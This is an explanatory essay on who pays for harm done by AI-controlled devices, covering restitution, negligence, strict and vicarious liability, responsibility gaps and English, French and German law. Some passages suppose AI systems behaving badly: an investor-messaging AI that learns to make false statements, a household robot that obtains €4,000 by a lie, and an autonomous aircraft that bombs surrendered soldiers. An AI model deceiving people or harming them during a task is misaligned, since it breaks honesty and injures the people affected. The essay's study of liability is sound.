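# Who makes good the harm done by an AI-controlled device, and whether the device itself could owe it

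## What restitution means, and who the parties are when a device does harm

An AI-controlled device is a machine or program that selects some of its own actions, such as a self-driving car, a household robot or a software agent with access to a bank account. Such devices sometimes injure people, break things or take money, and the victim bears the loss unless someone else pays. Courts have long had rules for moving a loss from the victim to another person. Judges and legislators made most of those rules with carts, dogs, employees and bottled drinks in mind, and courts now have to apply them to machines whose behaviour even the makers cannot fully predict.

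In English law, the device itself cannot be made to pay for the harm it does. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, starts from the point that nobody can sue or prosecute an AI system. A victim has to find a person or an organisation to hold responsible, and there may be half a dozen that were involved with the device without doing anything obviously careless.

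### Restitution, punishment and apology

Restitution means restoring victims to the position they were in before the harm, by payment, return or repair. The U.S. Supreme Court relied on that ordinary meaning in *Hughey v. United States* (1990). A trial court had convicted a man of a single offence involving stolen credit cards and ordered him to pay $90,431, a bank's losses on 21 cards. The Supreme Court held that the statute allowed restitution only for losses caused by the offence of conviction. The amount of restitution in this sense depends on the victim's loss, and someone has to link that loss to a particular event.

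Lawyers also use "restitution" more narrowly, for handing back a gain. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Restitution* gives the test for the most common form, unjust enrichment: the other party received something, it came from the claimant, and there is no good legal reason to keep it. No one has to have done anything wrong. A woman who receives €500 because a stranger mistyped an account number has to return it. A boy who breaks a €500 window has gained nothing, so he owes the €500 as restitution only in the wide sense. Below, "restitution" on its own has the wide sense, and "gain-based restitution" has the narrow one.

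Punishment is measured differently from restitution and usually has a different recipient. A fine reflects how serious the offence was and goes to the state, so it doesn't compensate the victim. A court can still order both in the same case. The statute before the U.S. Supreme Court in *Hughey* let judges order restitution "in addition to or in lieu of any other penalty", so a thief might have to serve a sentence and repay the bank, or only repay the bank.

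An apology admits the wrong and expresses regret, but it doesn't change who bears the loss. Its nearest equivalent in a civil court is an award of nominal damages, which courts give to recognise that a wrong took place, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts*. The same entry reports that no sum makes up for the loss of a limb or a child. For serious injuries, therefore, "restoring" someone means paying whatever amount a court can defend as the closest substitute.

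### Causing a harm, being to blame for it, owing its repair

These three usually travel together, which makes it easy to treat them as one thing. Each can occur alone.

A pedestrian faints without warning, falls against a stranger and breaks the stranger's wrist. The pedestrian caused the injury but is not to blame for it, and owes nothing under a rule that requires carelessness. A passer-by sees a small child face down in a shallow pond and walks on. Most people would blame the passer-by for the death, though the passer-by did not put the child in the water. In common-law countries (those whose law descends from England's), the passer-by generally owes no damages, because the law of civil wrongs there contains no duty to rescue. Because it sold a policy, an insurance company may owe €50,000 for a crash it neither caused nor could have prevented.

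A party is morally responsible for a harm if it is fitting to blame that party for it, or to demand that the party explain and repair it. People readily assign some of that blame to a machine, but someone else then has to bear that share of the loss. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), an experiment with mock jurors, the jurors assigned 15% of the fault to the AI system. If the company that deployed the system absorbed all of that share, the split would be 10% for the victim, 35% for the user and 55% for the company. If the user absorbed it instead, the user would pay more. If the victim absorbed some of it, the victim would collect less, even though the jurors had not found the victim any more at fault.

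Philosophers disagree about why a wrongdoer should owe repair. John Gardner, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, compares the duty to what is owed after a broken promise. Someone who promised to meet a friend for lunch at noon and is running late must still turn up at 12:15, because the reasons for keeping the promise still apply after noon. The reasons for not injuring a person likewise still apply after the injury, and become reasons to repair it. Richard Posner and other economic analysts of law see liability as a way to make people take worthwhile precautions. Posner thinks the victim receives the money mainly as an inducement to sue. Ernest Weinrib objects that this gives one reason for the defendant to pay somebody and another for the victim to receive something from somebody, but doesn't explain why this defendant owes this victim.

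The dispute matters more for devices than for ordinary accidents. Gardner holds that a debtor must be someone to whom reasons apply and who fell short of them. Posner holds that the right debtor is whoever would take better precautions if made to pay, which could be a company with no sense of having wronged anyone.

### The legal terms

A *legal person* is an entity that can legally hold rights, duties and property in its own name. Under English law, human beings and companies are legal persons but AI systems are not. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a statement that Lavy, Munden and colleagues wrote for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, examines how existing rules apply to AI harm that nobody intended. The taskforce is an industry-led group that publishes statements on English law and new technology. According to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the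 tools to address AI harms* (2026), the statement concludes that AI can neither owe duties nor incur liability in its own right. The statement does not bind judges, who have heard very few AI liability cases. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says an AI agent "can owe nothing", so the duty must fall on someone else. Some writers propose to change this by making devices legal persons.

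*Liability* means being legally bound to answer for a harm, usually by paying. It is *civil* when the injured party brings the claim and the remedy is normally money for that party. It is *criminal* when the state prosecutes and the court can fine or imprison. A civil claimant must show that the claim is more likely true than not, while a prosecutor must prove the charge beyond reasonable doubt. Most crimes also require a guilty mind, which many civil claims do not, and this creates a difficulty with machines. The Law Commission imagines a company that lets an AI system handle all its messages to investors. The system learns that false statements win more business and starts making them, and no employee reads the messages before they go out. The relevant English offence requires that someone knew a statement was false or was reckless about whether it was, and a prosecutor might be unable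 to prove either against the company.

*Negligence* is liability for failing to take the care a reasonable person would have taken. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) lists four elements in English law: a duty of care to the other person, a breach of that duty, harm caused by the breach, and loss. The duty goes back to *Donoghue v Stevenson*, a 1932 case about a snail in a bottle of ginger beer, in which the producer, not the retailer, had to answer for the harm. People must take reasonable care to avoid acts and omissions that could foreseeably injure their "neighbours", meaning those whom their conduct closely affects. Negligence can also be a crime if it shows a very grave disregard for other people's safety.

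Doing one's best is no defence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts the leading case, in which a farmer learned that his hayrick might catch fire by itself. He tried to reduce the danger but increased it, and the fire burned his neighbour's cottages. The court believed that he had acted to the best of his abilities but held him liable because the test was what a reasonable person would have done.

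Negligence law can also leave a victim without compensation, as the Law Commission illustrates with another imagined case. Engineers design a cleaning robot to recognise people and avoid hurting them, test it an enormous number of times without an injury, and meet every applicable standard. In one home it injures an infant, and nobody can find out why. The makers would do better to argue that they took every reasonable precaution, and so breached no duty, than that nobody could have foreseen the injury. In English law even a very small risk can count as foreseeable, and nobody needs to have foreseen the exact mechanism. If a court finds that the makers breached no duty, the infant's family recovers nothing in negligence. Writers on AI often call such a case a responsibility gap, meaning a harm for which blame or liability seems due although no one meets the conditions for bearing it. The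 Law Commission adds that many ordinary accidents already end with nobody liable, so a gap is not automatically a fault in the law.

*Strict liability* does not depend on fault, so it is the obvious candidate for filling gaps of this kind. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) calls it a work-around that lets claimants recover compensation when complicated technology makes cause or foreseeability hard to establish. The main European example is *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, which covers products, including software, that reach the market after 8 December 2026. A 1985 directive continues to govern earlier products. The injured person must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, though courts may presume some of this in difficult cases. A product is *defective* if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to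 expect or that the law requires.

*Vicarious liability* is liability for a wrong done by another, as an employer has for an employee. The wrongdoer must be a legal person, which excludes a robot even if it works for its owner. Whittaker, summarising the Taskforce's statement in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, explains that no one can therefore be vicariously liable for what an AI system itself does. But an employer can be vicariously liable for an employee who uses the system wrongfully.

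### The parties and what each controls

Eight parties recur when a device does harm. Firmware, in the table, is the software built into a device that runs its hardware.

| Party | Who that is | What they control |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The person or company the device belongs to | Where the device operates, who may use it, its upkeep, and often whether to install an update |
| User | Whoever gives it a task or has charge of it at the time; often the owner, sometimes a guest or an employee | The instructions, and the chance to watch it and switch it off |
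| Manufacturer | Whoever makes the device, has it made, or sells it under their own name | Design, testing and warnings, plus whatever they can still change after sale |
| Component maker | The supplier of a part, which may be a motor, a camera or an AI model | That part, though seldom the product around it |
| Firmware updater | Whoever writes or sends the software that changes the device after sale | What the update alters, how well they test it and when they release it |
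| Connected service | The provider of a digital service the device needs in order to work fully, such as speech recognition | The data and answers that reach the device while it runs |
| Insurer | The company that sold cover to any of the others | The price and terms of the cover, and only through these how carefully people behave |
| Victim | The person who suffers the loss | Their own care for their safety and money |

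One company can occupy several rows. A robot maker that writes its own updates and runs its own speech servers is the manufacturer, firmware updater and connected service. But the work can also be divided among many companies. The Law Commission breaks the making of an AI product into seven steps, from collecting training data to monitoring the finished system, and a different firm, perhaps in a different country, may carry out each one.

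The party closest to the accident does not always have the most influence over it. In the Law Commission's example of an AI system for medical diagnosis, the healthcare provider can stop using the system but may have had little say in its design. The firm that prepared the data for its final training never meets a patient but may have influenced the diagnoses much more.

The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) draws some of these boundaries according to who controls the product after sale. A product stays within the *manufacturer's control* if, among other things, the manufacturer can send it software updates, directly or through another firm. The directive's opening explanatory paragraphs treat developers of software, including firmware, as manufacturers in their own right. They also say that a connected service, such as live traffic data for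 a navigation system or temperature regulation for a smart fridge, counts as a component of the product when it is within the manufacturer's control. Ordinary internet access does not count as a component, because a robot maker does not control the household's broadband.

### The household robot

The following case is invented, and so are its figures.

Two days after a firmware update, a household robot worth €12,000 knocks a visitor down a staircase, which costs the visitor €90,000. In a second incident, the same robot obtains €4,000 from a neighbour by making a false statement that nobody told it to make.

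Several facts remain open: who wrote the update, whether it had anything to do with the fall, what the owner knew, whether the visitor was careless, whose account received the neighbour's €4,000, and whether anyone held insurance. The country and the date the robot went on sale are also open, and changing either can change who has to pay.

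## Whether anyone is morally responsible for what a device does

Suppose the household robot's owner had it serviced on time, accepted the update when it arrived and noticed nothing odd in the two days before the visitor fell. Suppose the manufacturer tested both the robot and the update with care. Some philosophers hold that nobody is morally responsible for an injury like this, and that such cases will become more common as machines learn more of their behaviour after sale. Their opponents reply that someone is responsible, because one person chose to sell the machine and another chose to switch it on. On either view the visitor has lost €90,000, so it also matters whether someone can owe compensation without being to blame.

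### The argument for a responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias named the problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He starts with ordinary tools, where the maker passes control of a device to the user by explaining in a manual what it will do. For a candle, common knowledge takes the place of a manual. Someone who burns the house down with a properly working candle is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the maker is responsible, because users don't expect candles to explode and can't allow for it.

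Nobody can write that kind of manual for a machine that goes on learning after sale. With one step added that Matthias mostly takes for granted, the argument runs:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between alternatives.
2. The maker of a learning machine cannot predict or control the particular things it comes to do.
3. The user cannot do so either.
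4. The machine is not a fitting target of blame.
5. So nobody is responsible for what it does.

The claim about makers depends on how such machines learn. In reinforcement learning, a machine tries out actions and adjusts itself according to the results. Matthias describes a system of 16 lifts in a 90-floor tower. The system has to adapt when a conference fills one floor for a week, then adapt back when the conference ends. It can do that only by trial and error, so it will inevitably make some errors. Even with a mathematical proof that waiting times will approach the best achievable, the system can still make mistakes along the way.

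Matthias gives another example that is very close to the household robot. Sony's AIBO, a robot pet on sale since 1999, could learn new movements. He imagines an advanced AIBO that learns that galloping saves battery power, gallops around the apartment and injures a small child. The maker did not program it to gallop, and the parents did not ask it to.

Matthias doesn't think someone is to blame for every loss. If a technician on Earth steers a Mars rover through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and the rover falls into a hole, nobody is at fault and society bears the cost through taxes or insurance. Similarly, according to *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, lawyers either trace harm done by an object back to a person or treat it as an "act of god". But Matthias mostly discusses moral responsibility and legal liability together, and since either can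 exist without the other, this makes the responsibility gap he describes look wider than it is.

### War crimes and the wish to punish

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not malfunctioned, and may have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge.

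Sparrow gives two reasons not to blame the weapon's programmers. They may have warned the army that it could attack the wrong targets, in which case whoever sends it into battle takes over the responsibility. And if the weapon really does learn and choose, blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. Sparrow would hold the commanding officer responsible for a weapon that is merely unpredictable, just as an officer who orders artillery fire is responsible for shells that land off target. But he would not extend this to a weapon that chooses its own targets, because the officer would then be blamed for decisions he or she did not control. He thinks blaming the machine itself would make sense only if it could suffer punishment.

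Sparrow concludes that armies should not use autonomous weapons, since a just war requires that someone can answer for the deaths in it. Housework has no such requirement. People sometimes fall off ladders when nobody is to blame, and this isn't a reason to stop selling ladders. Sparrow's argument also doesn't apply to devices with little or no autonomy, because any responsibility for what they cause belongs to the person who put them in a position to cause it. In 2007 he judged all existing machines to be well below the level of autonomy at which this stops being true. How close a household robot in 2026 comes to that level is open to dispute.

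Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), distinguishes compensation from punishment. He argues that people who suffer harm look for a culprit who deserves to suffer in return. He cites, among other evidence, work by the psychologists Carlsmith and Darley, who found that people may claim to favour deterrence but in practice punish according to desert. As robots cause more harm, people will look for culprits and often find none. The robot lacks the necessary mental capacities. Its makers neither intended the harm nor recklessly ignored the risk of it, and any remaining blame is divided among a large team, so each member bears little. Danaher thinks retribution requires at least gross negligence, so even a maker careless enough to lose a negligence case might not deserve it.

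A strict believer in punishing people as they deserve could answer that nothing is missing, because nobody who deserves punishment escapes it. Danaher accepts this but worries about what frustrated people will do, such as punishing someone who doesn't deserve it or losing faith in the law. In the staircase case, the owner is the most likely scapegoat, because the owner may be the only person involved whom the visitor has ever met.

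Danaher considers compensation a much smaller problem. Strict liability, a public insurance fund or vicarious liability (if the law extended it to robots) could compensate victims even if no one deserved punishment.

### Whether makers and users really lack control

Matthias is surely right that the manufacturer could not have predicted this fall on this staircase, but blame seldom requires such specific foresight. A drunk driver doesn't know whether the car will hit anyone, but does know that driving drunk makes a serious crash more likely. Makers of learning machines can have the same kind of knowledge about risks. Matthias dismisses such knowledge in a footnote because statistics about how well most lifts perform don't guarantee against errors. They don't, but they do help show whether it was reasonable to put the lifts into service.

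People do control that decision. Matthias partly concedes this in another footnote, where he allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without proper warnings, but he calls this "a different point". His critics base their case on that point. Simpson and Müller, in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2015), compare people who deploy nearly autonomous weapons to someone who hands a learner the car keys and doesn't come along. The learner can nearly drive, but that doesn't excuse the person who handed over the keys. Johannes Himmelreich, in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), likewise holds that commanders have control over whether their autonomous weapons do harm.

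Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, treats a self-driving car and its human supervisor as acting together. The car pursues its goals, while the supervisor can stop it or take over. Nyholm holds the supervisor responsible, much as an adult who robbed a bank with a child holding the gun would be responsible. The supervisor need not be inside the car. Nyholm also holds the car's makers responsible in a case where they monitor it and regularly update it so that it drives as they think it should.

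Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, agrees about who is responsible in these cases but doubts that a car can do anything together with a person. Köhler sees the car as an instrument and thinks people are responsible for what they do with it, just as they are when they use an animal.

This fits the household robot less well if someone else has just altered it. The robot's owner had two days with the new firmware, while a farmer may have had years to learn a dog's habits. If the manufacturer wrote the update and monitors the robots, the manufacturer resembles the makers in Nyholm's case, and the owner is less responsible.

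Someone who controlled the release of a machine is still not to blame unless releasing it was a bad decision. Danaher thinks it would be unfair to treat every release of a highly autonomous machine as reckless, because people don't treat the makers of other useful devices that way. He has more sympathy for a rule, announced in advance, that senior managers answer for their company's robots as commanders answer for their troops. But he points out that military rules of this kind have led to doubtful punishments. After the Second World War, American authorities executed the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita for crimes his troops had committed in the Philippines, although communications had broken down and he allegedly did not know about the crimes.

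Simpson and Müller distinguish reasonable releases from bad ones by whether the system meets its *tolerance level*, the reliability it ought to have. That level depends on what greater reliability would cost, how valuable the system is, how much harm its failures would do and who would suffer it. Engineers are to blame if a bridge collapses because they built it below that level, but nobody is to blame if they met it and the bridge gives way in a flood expected once in 300 years.

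A single accident doesn't always show whether a product meets its standard. Suppose 50,000 household robots are in use, and the standard is no more than one serious injury a year for every 10,000 robots. Robots that met this standard could still seriously injure five people a year, and the visitor may be one of them. Forty such injuries in the year after an update would be strong evidence that somebody released an update they should not have.

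So there is a responsibility gap, but it is smaller than the one Matthias described. No one is morally responsible for the harm that a machine still causes when it is as safe as it ought to be, and this is true of bridges as well as machines that learn.

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020), Tigard denies that there is a gap. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) sets out the reasoning. If responsibility traces back to a human, that human can answer for the harm. If it doesn't, and the machine is not a fitting target either, it is a mistake to demand that someone be responsible. This argument is persuasive about blame, but it does little to help a visitor who also wants an explanation and €90,000 in compensation.

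Peter Königs takes the middle position that the gaps are real but need not be a problem. Champagne objects in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* that a responsibility gap that nobody minds makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers no one. He may be right about the word "gap", but how much a particular gap matters still depends on what is missing.

### Four kinds of gap

*How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* (2024) points out that writers in this debate often mean different things by responsibility. Sparrow mainly asks who could deserve punishment, while others ask who has to explain and justify what happened. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four responsibility gaps in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*. The last column of the table applies them to the household robot.

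| Gap | What is missing | With the household robot |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame for the harm | Everyone who worked on the robot or used it has a good excuse |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their actions to one another | The owner cannot tell the visitor why the robot moved as it did |
| Public accountability | Public bodies' ability to explain their decisions to citizens | A city that lends such robots to residents cannot explain how its contractor's software works |
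| Active responsibility | Awareness of the duty to prevent harm, and the ability and will to act on it | Engineers check that the update improves performance and never ask whom it might hurt |

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think the culpability gap existed before learning machines. Large organisations have long divided work among so many people that none of them is clearly to blame, which is known as the problem of many hands. AI adds to this problem because the people involved find it harder to foresee or understand what the system does. *Find the Gap* (2024) also attributes much of the trouble to organisations, where staff seldom have to answer to the people they harm.

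Closing one of these gaps can leave another open. For example, an insurer could pay the visitor in full without anyone explaining the fall. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci list a lower chance of compensation among the harmful effects of a culpability gap, but the gap has this effect only where victims must show that someone was at fault.

### Owing repair without being to blame

Simpson and Müller discuss a malaria drug, mefloquine, that makes some patients hallucinate. If one patient in 1,000 is an acceptable rate for such a useful drug, and the actual rate is no higher, the company is not to blame when a patient hallucinates. But it is selling a product it knows can seriously harm people, and Simpson and Müller allow that it may owe compensation to those who are harmed.

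A distinction they borrow from the philosopher Judith Thomson and apply to deaths in war helps explain how this is possible. Someone *infringes* a person's right by failing to give them what they have a claim to. The infringement is also a *violation* if the infringer ought not to have done it. When an infringement is not a violation, nobody is to blame, but the victim still had a claim, and that may be a reason to compensate them.

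Jules Coleman's *Risks and Wrongs* (1992) made this idea part of *corrective justice*, the principle that whoever is responsible for a wrongful loss has a duty to repair it. For Coleman, a loss can be wrongful because someone infringed a right, even if they had good reason to. The usual illustration is a 1910 American case, *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* A crew kept their ship tied to a dock during a violent storm, and the ship battered the dock. The court made the shipowner pay for the damage, although keeping the ship there had been prudent.

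Ernest Weinrib understands corrective justice more narrowly in *The Idea of Private Law* (1995). He thinks a court that orders damages is undoing a wrong that one person did to another, so damages require a wrong. Making someone who took proper care pay would protect the victim but give no weight to the other person's freedom to act, so on this view the careful owner owes the visitor nothing.

Even on Coleman's view, the dock case gives the visitor only limited help. By replacing the ropes as they wore through, the crew knowingly saved the ship at the dock owner's expense. The robot's owner at most accepted a small chance that somebody would get hurt.

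In *Responsibility and Luck* (1988), Tony Honoré argues that people take credit for what they achieve, even when luck helped them, so it is fair that they also answer for the bad results of their conduct. He calls this *outcome responsibility*. He compares acting to betting, and thinks that over time a person of normal abilities should win more of these bets than they lose. In his view, a legal duty to pay damages requires something in addition to outcome responsibility, such as fault or an especially dangerous activity.

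The comparison with betting favours charging the manufacturer for harm done by a device. The owner gains some free time every week and then loses €90,000, seven and a half times the price of the robot. The manufacturer makes the same bet 50,000 times. If there are five injuries a year costing €90,000 each, it would need €450,000 a year, or €9 per robot, to pay every victim in full.

Bernard Williams, in *Moral Luck* (1976), describes a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. However sorry a bystander may be, the driver will feel something different, because he did it. Williams called this feeling *agent-regret*. Friends will rightly try to console the driver, but they would think less of him if he were consoled too easily. He may also want to do something for the child's family.

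Deriving a debt of a definite size from agent-regret is harder. The driver may do the right thing for the family and still fall far short of making up for their loss. The robot's owner is also less closely connected to the accident than the driver, who was at the wheel. The owner may have been in the garden at the time, and is more like someone whose carefully parked lorry rolls down a hill.

### Whether the careful owner should pay the €90,000

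The argument for making the owner pay is that the owner chose the risk. The owner brought a heavy machine into a house with stairs in order to do less housework. The visitor had no say in this and gained nothing from it. If neither of them is to blame, it seems fairer for the loss to fall on the one who took the risk in order to benefit. This would also explain why the owner might owe something but the pedestrian who faints and breaks a stranger's wrist does not, since the pedestrian didn't choose to faint and gained nothing from it.

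Simpson and Müller illustrate such one-sided risks well with a world borrowed from *The Wind in the Willows*, where only Toads have cars and the Rats, Badgers and Moles always walk. The walkers face a new danger that they never agreed to and don't benefit from. Simpson and Müller use the example to explain an objection to killer robots, and they go on to reject that objection. As long as few homes have a robot, a robot's owner is in much the same position as a Toad.

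But this argument applies more strongly to the manufacturer, which created the same risk in 50,000 homes and made money from each. It also weakens as more people own robots, because a visitor who keeps one at home exposes guests to the same danger. And it makes a large debt depend on luck. Two owners could buy the same robot, take the same care and install the same update, and one would owe nothing while the other owed €90,000, possibly more than that person has. If both the owner and the visitor are innocent, moving the loss from one to the other doesn't reduce it and adds lawyers' fees.

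These objections are strong enough that a careful owner probably has no moral duty to pay the whole sum out of savings. The owner still has a duty to give the visitor whatever explanation they can and to help with any claim against the manufacturer, which means keeping the robot and its records as they are. People who take on a risk of this size for their own convenience arguably also have a duty to make sure beforehand that a victim would be paid, for example by buying insurance. An owner who could easily have done that but didn't was not fully careful.

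The neighbour's €4,000 raises fewer moral difficulties. If the money reached the owner's account and is still there, the owner should return it as gain-based restitution, however careful they were.

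## When the owner or user has to pay

Depending on the country, a careful owner may be legally liable for a great deal even if they morally owe the visitor little. If the visitor fell in a house in Manchester, the owner would probably pay nothing, because an English court would look for something the owner did wrong. In Lyon, the same owner could owe the full €90,000, because a French court would mainly consider whether the robot was in the owner's keeping.

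### What a reasonable owner does

Owners can be careless in choosing a device, deciding where it works, supervising it and maintaining it. Someone who buys a warehouse robot to carry trays around a house full of toddlers has chosen carelessly, even if the robot works perfectly. A user who isn't the owner can be negligent too. For example, a guest who sends the robot upstairs with a heavy suitcase while someone is coming down may owe damages.

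In an English home, the Occupiers' Liability Act 1957 also requires whoever controls the premises to take reasonable care that visitors are reasonably safe there. A warning is enough only if it makes the visitor reasonably safe, so a sign on the front door reading "robot in use" does little to protect someone who has to climb the stairs to reach the bathroom.

How much care is reasonable depends on the risk. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), the American judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula. It is negligent to omit a precaution if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. On the earlier figures of one €90,000 injury a year for every 10,000 robots, P × L is €9 a year per robot. A stair gate that costs €80 and lasts ten years works out at €8 a year, so an owner would have to install it only if it prevented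 nearly all of these injuries. English judges don't usually do the arithmetic, but they weigh the same factors. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a cricket ball hit a woman in the road outside the ground. The House of Lords decided in the club's favour, largely because balls had landed there only about six times in 30 years.

A warning changes the calculation of whether an owner is negligent. Suppose the manufacturer tells owners that the new firmware sometimes misjudges the edge of a landing, that the yearly risk of a serious injury has risen to 1 in 100, and that a fix will arrive in two weeks. Two weeks of normal use now carry an expected loss of about €35, which the owner can avoid by carrying the laundry upstairs by hand until the fix arrives. An owner who goes on as before is probably negligent. So is an owner who has twice seen the robot lurch at the top of the stairs and done nothing, even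 if the manufacturer has noticed no problem. But the owner must have had a fair chance to act. A court would probably treat a red alert in an app that the owner opens every morning differently from an email that arrived an hour before the fall.

Expecting an owner to watch a household robot all day would be odd, since people buy one to avoid work. If the robot knocks someone off a step in half a second, even an owner watching from the hall could not have stopped it, so a failure to watch did not cause the fall. But the user of a machine that needs constant attention can be at fault for looking away. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a Florida jury in 2025 put about two thirds of the fault on a driver who had looked away from the road while using Tesla's driver-assistance system.

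Owners may usually rely on experts for technical work. In *Haseldine v Daw* (1941), a lift fell with a visitor inside because engineers had repaired it badly. The building's owner had hired a competent firm and had no means of checking the repair, so he was not liable, but the engineers were. An owner who accepts an update from the robot's manufacturer seems to be in much the same position, although ignoring an update that the manufacturer has marked as urgent may be negligent.

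### Liability without fault in France and Germany

Article 1242 of the French Civil Code makes people liable for harm done by things in their keeping. In the *Jand'heur* case of 1930, in which a lorry ran over a girl, France's highest civil court held that keepers cannot escape liability by proving they took care. They have to show an outside cause that nobody could have foreseen or resisted. A hidden fault in the thing itself does not count as an outside cause. If a moving object strikes someone, French courts also presume that it caused the harm.

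The keeper is whoever has the use, direction and control of the thing. The court settled on this test in the *Franck* case of 1941, after a thief stole a doctor's car and killed a postman with it. The doctor still owned the car but was no longer its keeper. (France now has a separate statute for road accidents, but the test still applies to other things.) Courts presume that the owner is the keeper, so the household robot's owner would have to prove otherwise.

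The owner's best argument would rest on a 1956 decision about oxygen cylinders that exploded during delivery. The court held that judges had to consider whether the carrier had any power over what went on inside the cylinders. Later decisions sometimes distinguished the keeper of a thing's structure, who can still be the manufacturer, from the keeper of its behaviour, who is whoever uses it. This distinction is hard to apply to a robot, because its software is part of its structure and also determines most of its behaviour, and the manufacturer can rewrite that software overnight. An owner could reasonably argue that they have the use of the robot but little direction or control of it, though how a French court would respond is uncertain.

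German law has no such general rule for things, but it has a strict one for motor vehicles. Under section 7 of the Road Traffic Act, the keeper must compensate anyone the vehicle injures in operation, except in cases of *force majeure*, meaning an extraordinary outside event. The keeper is the person who uses the vehicle on their own account and decides how to use it. Because the keeper need not be the driver, the rule was easy to extend to self-driving cars. The legislature kept keeper liability and raised the maximum compensation for deaths and injuries in one accident from €5 million to €10 million when automated driving causes the harm.

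A robot that carries laundry around a house is not a motor vehicle in this sense, so its German owner would be liable only for fault, under the Civil Code's general rule on wrongful injury. A visitor hit by a driverless car outside the house therefore has a much easier claim than one hit by a robot inside it. This is partly because legislators wrote the vehicle rule when cars were the dangerous machines that strangers were likely to meet.

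### Animal, employee or tool

Courts that have no rule for robots are likely to draw analogies to things they already have rules for. The table compares a household robot with the three usual analogies.

| Question | Dangerous animal | Employee | Tool | Household robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls it? | The keeper, with fences, leads and training | The employer, through instructions | Whoever is using it | The owner decides where and when it works, the manufacturer how it moves |
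| Who profits? | The keeper | The employer | The user | The owner saves time, and the manufacturer earns money |
| Who can insure? | The keeper | The employer | The user | Either, but the manufacturer knows the accident rate |
| Can it depart from its task? | Yes, by instinct | Yes, for reasons of its own | No | Yes, within the limits of its hardware and software |

Animals are an attractive model for AI-controlled devices because they are legal objects with wills of their own, and because owners can be strictly liable for them, as *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* points out. But liability for animals is not always strict. In England, under the Animals Act 1971, the keeper of a tiger is liable for any damage it does. The keeper of a dog is generally liable without fault only if the dog had a dangerous characteristic that was unusual for its kind or limited to particular circumstances,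 and the keeper knew of it. In Germany, keepers of pets are strictly liable, but keepers of working animals can avoid liability by proving that they took proper care.

Applying the rules for animals to a household robot would require someone to decide whether it is more like a tiger or a dog. If it is a dog, the English rule leaves the injured visitor without compensation, because the owner probably doesn't know about a characteristic that arrived with an update two days ago. A dog can't be reprogrammed remotely, and its bite reveals little about other people's dogs. But if 50,000 robots run the same firmware, a fault in one is probably a fault in all of them, and the manufacturer is far better placed than any owner to discover it.

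Anat Lior prefers to compare an AI system to an employee. *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2020) argues for holding the people behind AI systems strictly liable under *respondeat superior* ("let the master answer"), the American name for an employer's vicarious liability. Because the argument is by analogy, the machine would not have to become a legal person. On this view, an owner who did nothing wrong might still have to pay because, like an employer, the owner set the task, benefits from it and can insure against the risk.

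One difficulty is that an employer is liable only for an employee's wrongs. A robot cannot be negligent in the ordinary sense, so a court would need some standard for judging its movements, such as what a careful person would have done in its place. Departures from the task cause more trouble, because English employers have been able since *Joel v Morison* (1834) to avoid liability for an employee who was on "a frolic of his own". If the same limit applied to robots, the owner would escape liability whenever the robot did something nobody had asked for, and the victim could not sue the robot instead, as they could an employee. Lior's analogy therefore protects these victims only if the "frolic" exception does not apply to robots.

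It is also unclear who the employer would be. In *Mersey Docks v Coggins & Griffith* (1946), a harbour authority hired out a crane with its driver, who then injured a man. The hirers could tell the driver which cargo to move but not how to work the crane, and the House of Lords held the harbour authority liable. A robot's owner is in much the same position as the hirers. The owner can tell it to bring the laundry down, but the manufacturer's software determines how it passes a person on the stairs. The comparison with employees therefore supports liability for the manufacturer at least as strongly as for the owner.

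Treating the device as a tool is closest to existing law, since AI systems are legal objects wherever courts or legislators have ruled on their status. This approach also gives sensible answers for simple devices such as a robot vacuum cleaner, dividing liability between user and manufacturer much as Matthias divides responsibility for the candle. It works less well for a machine that chose its own route down the stairs, because the user was not controlling it and nobody may be able to identify a part that broke.

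Control should probably count for more than the other three questions in the table, because both parties profit from the device and either could buy insurance. A rule that makes owners pay even when they are not at fault is easiest to defend when they can reduce the risk, as the keeper of a tiger can by building a better cage.

### How responsibility moves to a company as automation rises

In September 2026, Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London in cars driven by software. Popa (2026) reports in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that a licensed driver must sit at the wheel, ready to intervene, and remains legally responsible throughout the journey, even while the software is driving.

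The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, which applies in Great Britain, would change this for vehicles that the government authorises as self-driving. The *user-in-charge* is someone in such a vehicle who could take control but is not controlling it. Under the Act, this person commits no offence through the way the vehicle drives itself. The immunity ends if the vehicle calls on the user to take over and the time allowed runs out. It does not cover unpaid tolls, the user's choice to leave the car in a bad parking place, or the user's own condition, so a drunk user-in-charge can still commit an offence.

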